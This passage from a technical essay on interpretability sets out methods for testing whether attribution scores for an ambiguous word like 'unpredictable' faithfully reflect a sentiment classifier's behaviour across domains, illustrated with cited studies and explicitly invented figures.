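Translation offers another kind of evidence, because a translation model often has to choose a different word for each sense. *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms* (2018) started from the hypothesis that a model translating an ambiguous noun would spread its attention over the context. According to a review, *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), the attention was more concentrated on the noun itself. But *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) examined the encoder, the part that reads the source text, and found more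 attention to context for ambiguous nouns than for nouns in general.

These findings are compatible if the encoder mixes the context into the noun's vector before the rest of the model uses it. In that case, a classifier could have used "steering" even if the explanation highlights "unpredictable" strongly and "steering" weakly.

A developer can still assemble a check from parts that researchers have tested separately, although nobody seems to have validated the whole:

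1. Collect uses of the word in each domain and label the sense of each use.
2. Compare the attribution scores by sense before pooling them.
3. Replace the word with a synonym that fits only one sense.
4. Keep the word and change the context that fixes its sense.
5. Delete the word and compare the effect with deleting a random word.
6. Repeat the checks with other training runs and attribution methods.

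### Collecting and labelling the uses

BERT can help choose which words to check. *Let's Play Mono-Poly* (2021) found that the similarity between BERT's vectors for different occurrences of a word roughly indicates whether the word has several meanings. This similarity is useful mainly for making a shortlist. With the multilingual version of BERT, it worked no better than a classifier that used only word frequency.

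Language models can also label the senses. *Inspicio* (2026) summarises studies in which top systems such as GPT-4o performed nearly as well as specialised models but worse than expert annotators, and made some errors on rare or subtle senses. "Unpredictable" is a subtle case, so it is probably better to ask the model whether the writer means the word as praise, a complaint or neither, and to have people check a sample of the answers.

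The domain does not determine a word's sense, since a film review may complain about an "unpredictable" sound mix and a car review may praise an "unpredictable" mountain road. Whoever labels the senses should see only the sentence, without the review's star rating or the classifier's prediction. Otherwise the labels may just reflect the overall verdict, and negative scores for the complaint sense would show little more than that the reviews were negative.

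Reviews are especially useful when the word's sentiment differs from the overall verdict. If an enthusiastic car review mentions unpredictable steering in snow, a classifier that separates the word's senses should still count "unpredictable" against the car.

### Comparing scores before pooling

*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) defines pooling as any function that gives one number to each pair of a word and a class. That single number merges the word's senses, as the averaged keyword scores did. Suppose a developer collects 100 uses of "unpredictable" as praise from film reviews and 100 as a complaint from car reviews, and every score refers to the logit for "positive".

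| Uses | Average score |
|---|---|
| Film reviews | +0.30 |
| Car reviews | −0.24 |
| Both together | +0.03 |

The pooled average makes the word look unimportant, although its average score is far from zero in both domains. Averaging each domain separately avoids this but leaves fewer uses per average, and averages over few uses can be extreme. With one pooling rule in the 2023 paper, a word gets the highest possible score if it occurs only once and is decisive in that use. The number of uses should therefore appear next to each average.

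Some evidence suggests that pooling word scores within groups gives more relevant results. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a small left-to-right model, to detect chatbots posing as customers. They pooled word scores separately for each "dialogue act", such as stating a hotel's area or the number of travellers. Removing the top words from the resulting lists changed predictions more than removing the top words from one overall list, for both datasets and both classes.

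However, a message that performs a particular dialogue act is more likely to contain the words listed for that act, so there are more words to remove. This overlap may explain part of the advantage. Yuan and colleagues did not group words by sense.

Two uses of a word can also differ when their scores are the same size. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) compared the gradients for "not" in four sentences. Their magnitudes were comparable, but the gradients were much more similar between sentences that used "not" as a negation in similar contexts. A developer with access to the weights can compare the gradient vectors for "unpredictable" in the same way, before reducing each to a single score.

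### Changing the word or its context

Synonyms can show which sense the classifier's output reflects. In another invented example, the positive logit is −0.2 for "The car has steering", −1.1 for "The car has unreliable steering" and +0.3 for "The car has surprising steering". If "unpredictable" gives −0.9, the classifier treats it much like "unreliable", whereas +0.4 would mean it treats the word more like "surprising".

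No study seems to have tested synonyms for this purpose, and they can mislead. "Surprising steering" is an odd phrase, so the model's output may reflect its oddness as well as its meaning. Synonym lists can also mix senses, as when Ivankay and colleagues' algorithm replaced "power" with "wattage" in a film review. It is safer to use several synonyms for each sense than just one, and to have people check that each fits.

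Changing the context keeps the word itself constant. But replacing "steering" with "plot" also changes the output through the nouns, so the developer should measure what the adjective adds in each context:

effect(word, context) = F(context with the word) − F(context without it)

If "unpredictable" raises the positive logit F next to "plot" and lowers it next to "steering", the context has reversed the word's effect. Testing many nouns, including "brakes", "handling", "ending" and "story", makes it less likely that the result depends on one familiar phrase.

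Rivière and Trott's result with "sort of" is a reason to also vary the distance between "steering" and "unpredictable", as in "The steering, even after a repair, is unpredictable". They also suggest comparing ambiguous words with unambiguous ones, such as "marinated pork". For sentiment, the control could be "excellent". If the effect of "excellent" also shrinks beside "steering", the classifier may just respond weakly to sentences about cars.

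People can help identify which context words to change. In *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?*, Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) collected the words that professional translators found useful for resolving ambiguous pronouns in about 14,000 translations, and compared them with the models' attention. A similar list for "unpredictable" would help in designing good experiments, but comparing the highlights with the list would measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

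### Deleting the word and repeating the test

The scores of +0.30 and −0.24 still need testing for faithfulness. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the classifier calls all 100 film reviews positive and all 100 car reviews negative. If the scores are faithful, deleting "unpredictable" should lower the probability of the predicted class in both domains.

| Domain | Fall without "unpredictable" | Fall without a random word | Difference |
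|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Car reviews | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Only the film score is clearly above zero. If the difference varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error of its mean over 100 reviews is 0.20/√100 = 0.02. The 95% confidence interval is then about 0.09 to 0.17 for films and −0.03 to 0.05 for cars.

The random words deleted for comparison must come from the same reviews, because random deletions can have larger effects in a new domain. Choosing only adjectives would make the control stricter, since many of the random words would otherwise be "the" or "of". Reviews in which the word opposes the prediction need a separate average, because deleting the word from them should raise the prediction's probability, and averaging those rises with the falls in other reviews would hide both.

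A small fall in probability does not prove that the car score is wrong. If the reviews also call the steering "dangerous", the classifier may predict "negative" with or without "unpredictable". Probabilities close to 1 hardly move, so the developer should also check the change in the logit.

Repeating the test with other attribution methods shows whether the score depends on the method. The comparison is more useful if the methods work differently, such as one that uses gradients and one that hides words, and if each finds both words in a planted token-in-context test.

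Retraining with other random seeds tests new classifiers rather than the deployed one. If the word's score in the car domain is negative in nearly every run, the training data probably support that use of the word. If the sign keeps changing, a finding about the deployed classifier may not hold after the next retraining, even if it is correct now.

### Telling three results apart

The score for car reviews could mean that the classifier separates the senses or that it applies the film sense to car reviews, or the score could be noise. The table continues the invented example about steering, in which the sentence without an adjective has a logit of −0.2.

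| Result | Logit with "unpredictable steering" | Effect beside "steering" | Effect beside "plot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the senses | −0.9 | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| Carries the film sense over | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No clear effect beside "steering" | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.8 |

If the classifier separates the two senses of "unpredictable", the word's effect changes sign with the noun, resembling the effect of "unreliable" in one context and "surprising" in the other. The developer should then report a separate score for each sense. The effect of "excellent" should stay positive in both contexts, because a classifier that reversed the effect of every adjective beside a car part would produce the same results for "unpredictable".

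The classifier applies the word's film sense to car reviews. The word still raises the positive logit when it appears beside "steering", so a positive attribution score is faithful. Training on labelled car reviews might correct the classifier's mistake, but changing the attribution method would not.

**The score is noise.** The word has no consistent effect in car reviews, whatever score the attribution method gives it, and the score may change sign between methods. In the example, "unreliable" and "surprising" do change the output, so the classifier is not ignoring all adjectives in that position.

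In the example, the average of −0.24 for car reviews is evidence against the film sense, but the deletion test cannot show whether the classifier has separated the senses or the result is noise. An effect of −0.7 in the short sentences would show that the classifier can treat the word as a complaint, and other negative words might then explain the small fall in the full reviews. An effect near zero, across many nouns and in the full reviews, would suggest noise.

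The short sentences show how the classifier can respond to the word, but not what determined its prediction for a particular review. To test whether the word affected that prediction, the developer can make the same replacements in the original reviews, including some where "unpredictable" is the only criticism.

Looking up the word's latent concept would not be a conclusive check either. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that 18% to 32% of the active sparse-autoencoder features in each layer of GPT-2 did not distinguish between senses of the same word.

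### Scoring phrases instead of words

Scoring "unpredictable steering" as a unit would keep the adjective and its context together. Turney's program did this in 2002 by extracting pairs of neighbouring words that matched certain grammatical patterns. Turney acknowledged not having shown that pairs were necessary for accurate classification. The patterns also miss some obvious cases, such as "The steering is unpredictable", where the noun and the adjective are not next to each other.

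*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that lets people choose the groups themselves. It hides different combinations of groups, asks the model for ten responses to each altered text, and estimates a Shapley value for each group. It also draws deletion and insertion curves to test the scores.

In a worked example, GPT-4o mini correctly decides not to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who dislikes raw meat. Scores for whole sentences had a fidelity of 0.77 on the tool's deletion and insertion measure. After the user separated phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish", fidelity rose to 0.96. This is one example, and it compares phrases with whole sentences, so it does not show that phrases are better than words.

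Boyle and colleagues also asked four experts to choose the most helpful of three explanations for each of ten texts. The experts chose human-made groupings 64% of the time, and those from two automatic methods 28% and 8% of the time. Because the automatic methods also group words, the study supports sensible groupings over awkward ones but, again, doesn't compare groupings with single words. The experts' choices also reflect how plausible the explanations seemed, not how faithful they were to the model.

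The deletion test is harder to interpret for groups. Boyle and colleagues plot the share of words removed rather than the share of groups, so that large groups do not have an unfair advantage. They still consider the test questionable for groups, and somewhat circular because the scores also come from removing text.

Larger units, such as sentences, can make explanations more stable. With SHAP, *More Than Words* found that the top quarter of sentences overlapped 12 to 67 percentage points more than the top quarter of tokens across repeated runs on the same model. But when the classifier was retrained, sentences were 4 to 25 points less stable than tokens on Wikipedia articles. Highlights also made people less accurate at labelling film reviews. They were right 87% of the time without highlights, 84% with highlighted sentences and 80% with highlighted words. The study used BERT, RoBERTa and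 their smaller versions, and did not test phrases.

Phrases are also rarer than words. The 100 uses of "unpredictable" in car reviews might include only 12 of "unpredictable steering", with the rest divided among brakes, engines and gearboxes. Pooling phrases about similar parts would give larger samples, but the developer would again have to decide which uses belong together.

The main loss is that a phrase score hides what happens inside the phrase. Suppose that "unpredictable plot" raises the positive logit by 2. The classifier might give each word +1 wherever it appears, or it might respond only when both words are present. The phrase score is +2 in both cases, but only the second classifier uses the noun to interpret the adjective. Four runs of the model can distinguish them:

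interaction = F(both words) − F(adjective only) − F(noun only) + F(neither)

The interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the classifier that adds the two words' effects, and 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 for the classifier that needs both words. Reporting this number beside the phrase score restores some of the lost detail, but three of the four texts lack at least one of the two words and may be unnatural. Each word added to the phrase doubles the number of combinations.
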